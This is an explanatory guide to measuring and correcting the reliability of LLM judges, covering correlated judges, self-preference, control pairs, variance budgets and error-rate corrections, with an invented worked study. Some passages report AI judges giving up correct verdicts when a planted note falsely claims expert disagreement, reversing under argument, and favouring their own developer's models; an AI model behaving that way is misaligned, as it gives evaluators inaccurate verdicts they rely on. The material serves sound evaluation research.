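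Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The correlation averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on MNLI raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

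These judges are no longer current, and sorting sentences differs from scoring long answers, so evaluators should measure $r$ on their own material. They need correct labels for this, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Kohli's data, the estimate settled after about 200 items.

The formula also doesn't account for errors that are constant across outputs. If every judge adds half a point to every answer, the correlation doesn't change, and averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove the error. A faulty rubric can also lead capable judges from several vendors to make the same mistake, as Rodrigues's correction showed.

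### Leaving out one judge at a time

A leave-one-judge-out check recalculates the result without each judge in turn, which shows whether the conclusion depends on one of them. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) used this check on a test of originality. Ten models wrote 1,800 descriptions of alien creatures. Three judges marked whether each of ten features, such as how the creature moves, was typical of Earth animals, and the score was the number of features that were not.

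The researchers compared each judge's ranking of the ten models with the ranking from the other two judges. They decided in advance to count the rankings as stable if the rank correlation was at least 0.9.

| Judge left out | Correlation with the other two | Models whose rank differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 2 |

Two of the three judges passed, and Claude narrowly failed. The main text says all three passed, but the results in the appendix don't support that. The explicit rules probably helped, since deciding whether a creature rolls or walks depends less on taste than deciding whether a story is good.

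The researchers also checked for self-preference by excluding the judge made by a model's own developer. If that judge had been inflating the model's score, the model should have dropped in the ranking. Three of the four models with a judge from the same developer kept their rank, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth.

The unchanged order is weak evidence against self-preference, because GPT-6 Luna was already last and couldn't drop. Gemini 3.8 Flash led the next model by 0.36 points, and its related judge had a third of the weight. Removing that judge would have changed the order only if it had scored Flash more than a full point above the next model.

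Scores give a more sensitive test than ranks. If a GPT judge scores a GPT model 0.6 points higher than the other judges do, and scores unrelated models 0.4 points higher, then 0.4 points of the gap come from the judge being more lenient overall, and only the remaining 0.2 suggests self-preference.

Removing a judge from the panel can't reveal a bias all the judges share. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in rank, even after the researchers controlled for who wrote it. If every judge rewards length, the result will hold up no matter which one the evaluator removes.

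### When every judge is related to a candidate

The strongest judges often come from the same developers as the models under test. A panel with one judge per developer gives every candidate a judge from its own developer, but the resulting biases don't cancel out if some judges favour their own developer's models more than others do.

The evaluator can instead ignore each judge's verdicts on its own model. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth with an average of 4.30 (lower is better), ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. If each model's verdict on itself is excluded, the published averages imply about 4.67 for Sol and 4.47 for Sonnet, so the two swap places. If models from the same family also favour each other, the evaluator should ignore each judge's verdicts on its whole family.

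Excluding judges related to a candidate leaves each candidate with a different set of judges, and a candidate that loses a lenient judge will look worse. The evaluator first has to adjust for how severe each judge is, using outputs that all the judges may score. For a direct comparison between two candidates, it's simpler to use only judges unrelated to either. If there are none, a weaker judge from another developer can be a check, but it may disagree because it is less capable. Blind human labels on a random subset are a more independent check, and are particularly useful when the candidates are close.

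The problem is smaller when one chatbot wrote both sets of outputs. If a judge adds half a point to everything that chatbot writes, the bonus cancels when the evaluator compares the chatbot's supportive answers with its plain ones. But the bonus may not cancel if the instruction changes how closely the answers match the judge's usual style. The plain answers may be closer, so the evaluator should check whether related and unrelated judges find a similar gap between the two conditions.

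### Why reviewers should not see earlier verdicts

Showing one judge another's verdict can make a panel look more reliable while making the verdicts they agree on less accurate. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68, and 4 of those shared verdicts (6 percent) are wrong. If the second judge instead sees the first's verdict and gives way in 40 percent of their disagreements, they agree on about 81 questions, but 13 percent of the shared verdicts are wrong. The second judge is still right on 80 questions, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

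*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how firmly judges hold a verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compared 100 pairs of stored answers at temperature zero. An exact repeat changed 1 percent of verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the rejected answer reversed 49 percent of verdicts, and claiming that experts disagreed with the judge reversed 74 percent.

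A challenge corrected 54 percent of the wrong verdicts but overturned 45 percent of the right ones. About two thirds of the original verdicts matched human preferences, so 64 percent of the reversals on labelled pairs changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, and 19.4 percent of verdicts changed, with no net movement towards the answer they argued for. This implies the judges changed a verdict about as often when the message supported it as when it opposed it. The challenge itself seems to have had more effect than the argument, though that doesn't explain why the first test produced so many more reversals. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may change their verdicts more or less often.

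More recent judges with tools are vulnerable too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

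In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the agent because of the note. In 67 to 75 percent of their harmful reversals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert, so asking such a judge to look harder wouldn't solve the problem.

The note also helped in some cases. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18 percent of its correct verdicts but corrected 30 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a contrary note does more harm than good if a judge is right more than about 63 percent of the time. Only about a third of the helpful reversals the researchers classified came from a better investigation. Adding an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals to 5 percent and its helpful ones to 12 percent.

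Evaluators can keep some of that benefit by first collecting each judge's verdict in a separate conversation and locking it. They can then run a second, informed round on the disagreements and store its verdicts separately, so that they never replace the independent ones.

The wording of the second-round prompt also matters. Brown and colleagues found that asserting a fault influenced the judge far more than asking it to check for one. Attributing the claim to an earlier LLM judge instead of an expert reduced the effect, but it was still substantial. For the fence answers, "Check the claim about peeling" is therefore a better prompt than "Another reviewer found this answer inaccurate". A changed verdict deserves weight if the judge can identify something it had missed in the stored answer and someone else can confirm that it's there.

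## Planning, analysing and reporting a full rejudging study

Suppose an evaluator suspects that telling a chatbot to be supportive makes its answers less useful. The chatbot answers 200 household questions twice, once with the instruction and once without, and the evaluator keeps all 400 answers fixed. Three judges compare the supportive and plain answers to each question under two rubrics and in both orders, and the evaluator runs each combination three times. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 verdicts per pair, or 7,200 calls in total. The study and its results are invented.

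### What to decide before the first run

With 36 verdicts on every pair, an evaluator who chooses the analysis after seeing the verdicts can often find a judge, rubric or order that supports their original hunch. Saving a dated analysis plan before the first judge call prevents this.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the supportive instruction, this chatbot's answers to household questions serve the user less well |
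| Primary configuration | Three named judge versions with equal weight, the usefulness rubric, both orders, the average of three runs |
| Failure rule | The claim fails if the 95 percent interval includes zero, or if the average drops below 0.10 when any one judge is left out |
| Second rubric | Puts accuracy first; a different result there limits the claim but doesn't refute it |
| Excluding a judge | More than 1 percent unreadable verdicts, or failure on the control pairs |
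| Replacement judge | One named version |

A verdict counts as 1 if the plain answer wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if the supportive answer wins. The score for one run is the average over both orders, and the mean difference between the conditions is the average over all questions. A mean difference of 0.10 indicates that in 100 comparisons the plain answer wins ten more times than it loses. The evaluator has decided that a smaller difference would not justify dropping the instruction.

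The accuracy rubric should not be much longer than the usefulness rubric, because the extra length alone could change verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges apply a rule more leniently when it is part of a longer list. In one case, a chatbot had encouraged a user to give melatonin to a ten-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 called this a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it checked the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably reduce it.

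### Where the budget goes

The score of a single run varies for four reasons. With $n$ questions, $K$ judges and $R$ runs per judge, the standard error of the mean difference is the square root of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt} \times \text{judge}}}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nKR}$$

- The prompt variance, 0.25 here, arises because the instruction harms some answers more than others.
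- The judge variance, 0.01, reflects how much judges differ in their average preference for plain answers. Severity offsets play no part, because they cancel within each pair.
- The prompt-by-judge variance, 0.10, covers reactions specific to one judge and one question. One judge may particularly dislike cheerful answers about wiring.
- The run noise, 0.20, is the variation between unchanged repeats.

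For one judge run once, the sum is 0.00125 + 0.01 + 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.01275, so the standard error is about 0.113. The judge variance is the smallest of the four components, but it makes up 78 percent of the sum because neither more questions nor more runs reduce it.

| Judging under one rubric | Calls | Standard error if the judges are a random sample | Standard error for the named judges only |
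|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 400 | 0.113 | 0.052 |
| One judge, ten times | 4,000 | 0.109 | 0.043 |
| Three judges, once each | 1,200 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Three judges, three times each | 3,600 | 0.070 | 0.039 |

Running one judge ten times is less precise than running three judges once, and costs more than three times as much. Apollo Research (2026) similarly found that averaging over several judges worked better than resampling one when judging coding sessions with planted failures.

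The 0.071 is right only if the three judges are a random sample of all the judges the evaluator might have used. But evaluators choose well-known models they can afford, and these may share training data and preferences. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) argues for discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Three judges also give a very poor estimate of the judge variance. Even if they were a random sample with normally distributed preferences, the 95 percent interval for that variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it.

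The last column of the table avoids the problem by limiting the claim to the named judges. This removes the judge term, and the result describes what these three models prefer on average.

A small pilot on separate questions can provide the other variance components. Run noise is half the average squared difference between two runs of the same judge. The covariance between two judges' scores estimates the prompt variance. To estimate the prompt-by-judge variance, the evaluator takes the difference between two judges' single-run scores on each question, halves the variance of these differences, and subtracts the run noise. If the differences have a variance of 0.60 and the run noise is 0.20, the estimate is 0.60/2 − 0.20 = 0.10.

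With these components, judging every question three times is a poor use of 7,200 calls. The evaluator needs repeats to measure test-retest disagreement, but repeating 50 questions would be enough for a rough figure. Judging 500 questions once in each of the 12 set-ups takes 6,000 calls, and two further runs on 50 of them take the remaining 1,200. The standard error for the named judges falls from 0.039 to about 0.026. This plan only works if the evaluator can still collect answers to 300 more questions.

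### Assigning judges in rotation

When even one run per judge is too expensive, each pair can go to a single judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions and then assigning the judges in turn, so the first question goes to judge one, the second to judge two, and so on. If the questions divide evenly among the judges, differences in the judges' average preferences cancel. With 200 questions and three judges, two judges get 67 questions and one gets 66, which leaves a bias of at most 1 percent of the largest offset of any judge. Without the shuffle, a file that repeats three topics in order would send all the questions on one topic to one judge.

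In the invented study, rotation takes 400 calls and has a standard error of about 0.078 if the judges are a random sample. That's close to the 0.071 from three times as many calls. Picking a judge at random for every question would do almost as well here, because the judge variance is small in a paired comparison. Rotation matters more for separate scores, where severity offsets don't cancel.

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of allocating five judge calls per question on MT-Bench. They drew 5,000 subsamples and counted how often the top model differed from the full five-judge panel's top model.

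| How the five calls were used | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Five answers, one judge each in rotation | 20% |

Rotation beat the full panel partly because it covered five different answers per question, while the panel used all its calls on one. A rejudging study with one stored answer per question and condition can't gain that advantage. In such a study, running every judge on every pair is more precise than rotation but takes more judge calls.

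A judge's severity offset from one set of outputs may be wrong for another, so subtracting it is not a reliable substitute for rotating the judges. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench and among the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental-health support. Rotation itself removes only average differences between the judges, not their reactions to particular questions or a bias they share.

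Rotation also limits a rejudging study, because if each pair has only one judge, nobody can count how many verdicts change when the judge changes. A sensible compromise is to run all the judges on a core set of pairs and use rotation for any extra pairs.

### Control pairs with a known answer

Some pairs should have an obvious correct verdict. An identical pair contains the same answer twice, so the judge should call a tie. A planted pair contains a sound answer and a copy with a deliberate fault, such as a claim that one coat of fence paint lasts 20 years.

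*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on both kinds of control. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. For a judge, it means picking a winner between two identical answers.

The researchers took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories. They paired the benchmark's preferred answer to each question with itself and with a rejected answer of similar length. Before running anything, they set two conditions for passing. A judge had to pick a winner in fewer than 5 percent of identical pairs, and the lower 95 percent limit on how often it picked the preferred answer over the rejected one had to be at least 75 percent. Two Qwen models judged the pairs with a neutral prompt and a strict one.

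| Judge and prompt | Winner picked in identical pairs | Better answer picked | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

All four combinations passed the test with identical pairs, but both strict prompts missed the other threshold. A judge that calls everything a tie would score perfectly on identical pairs, so those pairs are of little use alone. In an earlier test with constructed answers, a strict prompt stopped Qwen 2.5 32B from picking winners between equally good answers, which it had done 26 percent of the time. But with that prompt the judge detected a small real difference only 50 percent of the time, down from 94 percent, and called the missed cases ties.

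Pooling different kinds of control can hide a real problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 identical pairs that contained text, but picked a winner in all 80 that were empty or contained only spaces. The pooled error rate of 67 percent is therefore no use for judging how it handles ordinary answers. In a larger test, another judge passed both thresholds overall with the strict prompt, but picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions.

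The researchers describe their thresholds as working rules, and another study may need different ones. With no errors in $m$ identical pairs, the upper 95 percent limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, so a study needs about 60 error-free pairs to bring the limit below 5 percent. A gpt-oss model made two errors in 102 pairs, which puts its upper limit at about 6 percent.

The invented study therefore adds 60 identical and 60 planted pairs, mixed randomly with the real ones. For a lower limit of 75 percent, a judge must pick the sound answer in at least 51 of the 60 planted pairs. The controls add 1,080 calls if the planted pairs run in both orders and everything runs once for each combination of judge and rubric.

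The planted fault should resemble the fault that the claim is about. Soumik found that five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88 to 100 percent of the time, but truncation is easy to spot. A supportive answer is more likely to omit a warning than to be truncated, so the evaluator could replace a warning with a harmless sentence of the same length. Testing judges only on good answers would be even worse. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 judges recognised valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but identified less than 25 percent of invalid feedback.

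### Analysing the verdicts by question

The 36 verdicts on one pair all concern the same question, so they are not 36 independent observations. Usami and colleagues likewise never count repeated or reversed calls as independent.

Under the primary rubric, three judges with three runs each give 1,800 run scores. Treating these scores as independent would give a standard error of √(0.56/1,800), or about 0.018. The correct standard error for the named judges is 0.039, so the resulting confidence interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

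A bootstrap by question avoids this error without requiring any variance components:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, take all its verdicts together.
3. Recalculate the mean difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

If several prompts are variants of one question, the evaluator should resample them together as a group. Zhu, for example, had 180 usable answers to 13 questions and resampled the 13 questions.

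Suppose the three judges' averages are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08. The overall mean is 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.28 for these three judges. Without the first judge, the mean is 0.15, which is still above the 0.10 in the failure rule, so the claim still holds. The claim would be harder to defend for LLM judges in general, because the interval widens to roughly −0.02 to 0.42 if the evaluator treats the three as a random sample and estimates the judge variance from their averages.

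Suppose the evaluator had no plan and reported the most favourable set-up. The first judge prefers whichever answer comes first, so its average is 0.41 when the plain answer comes first and 0.19 when it comes second. Reporting 0.41 would accurately describe one set-up, but the figure would be twice the planned estimate.

Searching through configurations can also produce false positives. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Results from configurations that share the same answers are correlated, which usually lowers the chance, but it remains above 5 percent.

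An evaluator who wants to test several configurations can use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The evaluator compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In Soumik's comparison of ways to reduce bias, two improvements with p-values of 0.004 and 0.011 were significant before the correction but not after.

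### What more comparisons can't separate

A regression can estimate several effects at once, but it can't recover information that the verdicts don't contain. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes using a Bayesian regression to assess the judges and answer the main research question at the same time.

Suppose the supportive answers include encouragement and the plain ones don't. If judges prefer the plain answers, those answers may be more useful, or the judges may just dislike encouragement. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why comparisons alone can't settle this. In the usual model, the log-odds that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ when it comes first are

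$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is the amount of some feature such as encouragement, $c$ is the judge's taste for that feature, and $\kappa$ is its preference for the first position. Add any number $\delta$ times $x$ to every answer's quality and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The two changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same.

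With $x$ = 1 for supportive answers and 0 for plain ones, and the position effect removed, suppose the plain answer wins with log-odds of 0.4. Each of these explanations fits the data perfectly:

| Quality advantage of the plain answer | Judge's taste for encouragement | Log-odds that the plain answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The claim is false in the last row. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because judging both orders reveals $\kappa$.

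Xu and colleagues checked the problem on 48 combinations of judges and answer sets. Every value of $c$ fitted the verdicts equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help identify it. Software that reports a "debiased" score still has to choose a value, usually by assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. In their experiments, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It helped on LLMBar, where many worse answers look attractive, but hurt on two other datasets. For example, if longer answers really are better, correcting for length removes some of their real advantage from the score.

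One solution is to collect trusted labels on a few pairs and check whether the correction improves agreement with them. With at least ten labelled items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, although the data are consistent with a rate of up to 6 percent.

The other way is to present the same content in two forms. The evaluator could add an empty phrase of encouragement to 60 plain answers and have the judges compare each with its original. The advice is identical, so any preference is an estimate of $c$. In a similar test with factual answers, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version in every pair with equal content.

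This works only if the added phrase leaves quality unchanged. An encouraging phrase may contribute to the harm if the user is about to make an expensive mistake. Researchers have to specify in the rubric whether tone counts, because they can't determine that from the statistics.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Even a perfect judge can get a low KR-20, the coefficient for consistency among checklist items, if the answers vary little. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists with known correct verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so the low value is not evidence of a poor judge.

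Two statistics resemble the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions but measure other things. The dependability index depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark. At pass marks of four to seven points, the judge's decisions were right 90 to 96 percent of the time, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. Livingston–Lewis accuracy reflects whether a pass or fail would stay the same with a different sample of checklist items, and it was only 0.75 to 0.85 even for the error-free verdicts.

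Zhu recommends also calculating every such coefficient on correct labels. Error rates describe the judge more directly. The judge here accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would be a good start.

Measuring error rates requires labels, which also allow the evaluator to estimate the panel's effective votes and correct a result for judge error. When the labels come from people, the evaluator has to choose between labelling more pairs and using more raters per pair. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation of this choice by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Many examples with a few raters each worked best for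 agreement with the majority vote. Capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten raters per example.

### What to report

Google's audit guidance of October 2026 covers part of this plan. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends repeating judgments on the same output, using chance-corrected agreement to compare judges with people, and running at least two models. The guidance treats large swings between repeats as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but nearly equal pairs can also cause them. It also suggests that consensus between models can reveal falling evaluation quality without immediate human review. That check would miss errors the models share, so the control pairs and human labels are still necessary.

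A single win rate or ranking leaves out most of what a reader needs. Feuer and colleagues warn that Elo-style rankings, which turn wins and losses into one rating per model, can look stable because they hide uncertainty. The report should give the planned result first, then the results that could have overturned it.

| Report | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Plan | Saved before the first run; no later changes |
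| Outputs | 400 stored answers with hashes, one per question and condition; no exclusions |
| Judge configurations | Three dated versions, both rubrics in full, sampling settings and harness |
| Blinding | Instruction hidden; judges guessed the condition in 71% of pairs; false labels moved the mean by 0.03 |
| Unreadable verdicts | 22 of 7,200, at most 0.6% for any judge |
| Primary result | 0.20 in favour of plain answers (95% interval 0.12 to 0.28), for these three judges |
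| Each judge | 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08 |
| Leaving out each judge in turn | 0.15, 0.19 and 0.26 |
| Each order | 0.27 with the plain answer first, 0.13 with it second |
| Unchanged repeats | 27, 30 and 33% of outcomes changed |
| Accuracy rubric | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23); excess disagreement of 6 points with the usefulness rubric |
| Identical pairs | No winner picked in 60 pairs, for every judge and rubric |
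| Planted pairs | Sound answer picked in at least 52 of 60, for every judge and rubric |
| Encouragement added to plain answers | Judges preferred the original by 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) |
| Human labels | 100 pairs labelled blind; kappa of 0.55 with the panel's majority verdict |
| Not tested | Fresh answers from the chatbot, other chatbots, other kinds of question |

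## What blind review can show about a model's behaviour

Suppose the evaluator now wants to claim that the supportive instruction makes the chatbot more flattering. This is a behavioural claim, a statement about what a model tends to do under stated conditions, so it also covers answers beyond the stored ones.

The judges read the same 400 answers again, one at a time, and decide whether each one flatters the user. The rubric borrows the definition of sycophancy that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses in its audits: the model puts agreement with the user above accuracy, or gives excessive praise. The judges flag more supportive answers than plain ones. The claim still depends on everything in this table:

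| What has to hold | Evidence it needs | Can rejudging supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scores repeat | Unchanged repeats | Yes |
| They survive new configurations | Other orders, rubrics and judges | Yes |
| The flagged answers really flatter the user | Blind human labels, or facts that settle the matter | Only in part |
| The chatbot flatters users at the stated rate | Fresh answers and a correction for judge error | No |
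| The instruction caused the difference | Randomised conditions | No |
| The effect holds on other prompts | New questions and new wordings of the instruction | No |

Rejudging can cast doubt on whether the flagged answers are flattering. If half the flags disappear with another judge, one of the two judges must be wrong about those answers. But agreement between judges can't confirm the flags, because judges can agree for the same wrong reason, as Ba and colleagues point out. Agreement with human labels has to be checked separately. In the study by Norman and colleagues, even the judge that agreed most with the human labels on MT-Bench had a kappa of only 0.51.

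### Correcting a rate for judge error

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of flattering answers that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other answers that it leaves unflagged. Let $\theta$ be the true share of flattering answers and $p$ the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of the flattering answers that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

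$$p = \theta \cdot \text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}) = \theta(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1) + (1 - \text{Sp})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. The formula doesn't work if the judge flags flattering and harmless answers equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

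Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 200 supportive answers, or 12 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3 percent. With a specificity of 0.88, the corrected rate is zero. Such a judge would flag 12 percent of the answers from a chatbot that never flattered anyone, so the result is compatible with no flattery.

The evaluator therefore has to know the specificity precisely. If people label 100 answers as unflattering and the judge leaves 95 of them unflagged, the 95 percent interval for specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. Across that range, the corrected rate rises from about 1 to 13 percent.

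Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include all the sources of sampling error. With $n$ judged answers and a separate set of $m_0$ unflattering and $m_1$ flattering answers labelled by people, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

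With $n$ = 200, $m_0$ = 100 and $m_1$ = 50, the standard error is about 4.1 points, and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 17 percent. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 41 percent of the variance and uncertainty about sensitivity only 3 percent, because few of the answers are flattering. Labelling more unflattering answers would therefore help much more than labelling more flattering ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each type and using the first estimates to divide the rest.

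Flattering answers are also harder to find. At a rate of 9.3 percent, people would have to label about 540 random answers to find 50. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would be less work, but it would measure how many flags are right without finding any flattery that the judge missed.

### A false effect that repeats

The correction matters even more in a comparison, because the judge's error rates can differ between the conditions. Suppose 5 percent of the answers are flattering in both conditions, so the instruction has no effect on flattery. It does make the answers warmer, though, and the judge often mistakes warmth for flattery. Its sensitivity is 0.80 throughout, but its specificity is 0.95 for plain answers and 0.85 for supportive ones. In 2,000 answers per condition, the judge would on average flag these numbers:

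| | Plain | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers that it flags | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other answers that it flags | 95 of 1,900 | 285 of 1,900 |
| Total flagged | 175 (8.75%) | 365 (18.25%) |

The flattery measured by the judge more than doubles with the instruction. Repeating the run would give nearly the same result, as would using any other judge that scores warmth as flattery. Judging more answers would only narrow the confidence interval around a false effect of 9.5 points.

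If the evaluator estimates the error rates on plain answers and applies them to both conditions, the correction makes the comparison worse by widening the gap between the conditions from 9.5 points to 12.7. This is because it divides the observed gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 here. With separate error rates for each condition, both corrected rates are 5 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which the judge's errors reversed the result. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, but the judge approved its responses 12.7 points less often (95 percent interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge approved 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct responses and only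 74.6 percent of Gemma's.

Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's responses widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful, because the judge's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Some of these apparent errors may be sound judgments, because the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key recorded only whether the final choice was right. Gemma may have explained its correct answers less well. The scores would still mislead anyone who used them to compare accuracy.

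A judge's error rates can differ enough between conditions to bias a comparison even when a test finds no significant difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in judge quality (sensitivity + specificity − 1) included zero. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. In the flattery example, a test using 100 labelled unflattering answers per condition would detect the difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.85 only about two times in three.

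Fiedler had the most success with a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on a random sample in each condition:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge rate on the rest} - \text{judge rate on the sample})$$

Suppose people label 60 supportive answers and find that four, or 6.7 percent, are flattering. The judge flags 20 percent of those 60 and 17.1 percent of the other 140. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the PPI++ estimate is 6.7 − 0.2 × 2.9, or about 6.1 percent. PPI++ sets $\lambda$ lower for a worse judge, so with a useless judge the estimate stays at the human rate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

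An evaluator who has labels from only one condition must assume that the judge makes the same errors in the other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers, relies on a similar assumption. An LLM judge decided whether comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. They describe the assumption as plausible but untested.

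### A fault that every judge misses

Judges can also miss a fault almost entirely, as *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found in Rwanda. Language models and local clinicians answered questions from community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians, working in two groups, then rated about 3,000 answers to 524 of the questions on 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, used the same criteria.

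One criterion was whether an answer avoided bias based on traits such as age, gender or ethnicity. The clinicians found problems in some answers, but the judges gave almost every answer full marks. Combining the judges into juries didn't help, because a weighted average of full marks is still full marks. The judges didn't have this problem with the related criterion of understanding the local context.

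Across all the criteria, the average kappas were:

| Comparison | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The same LLM judge, run again | 0.90 |
| Two LLM judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| An LLM judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

An evaluator who had only rejudged these answers would have found, very consistently, that almost none of them were biased. But the study doesn't prove that the clinicians were right. They were general practitioners with three to five years of experience, and only two of them scored each answer. They were also more likely to give high marks to answers by other clinicians, which could reflect favouritism or strengths that the judges missed.

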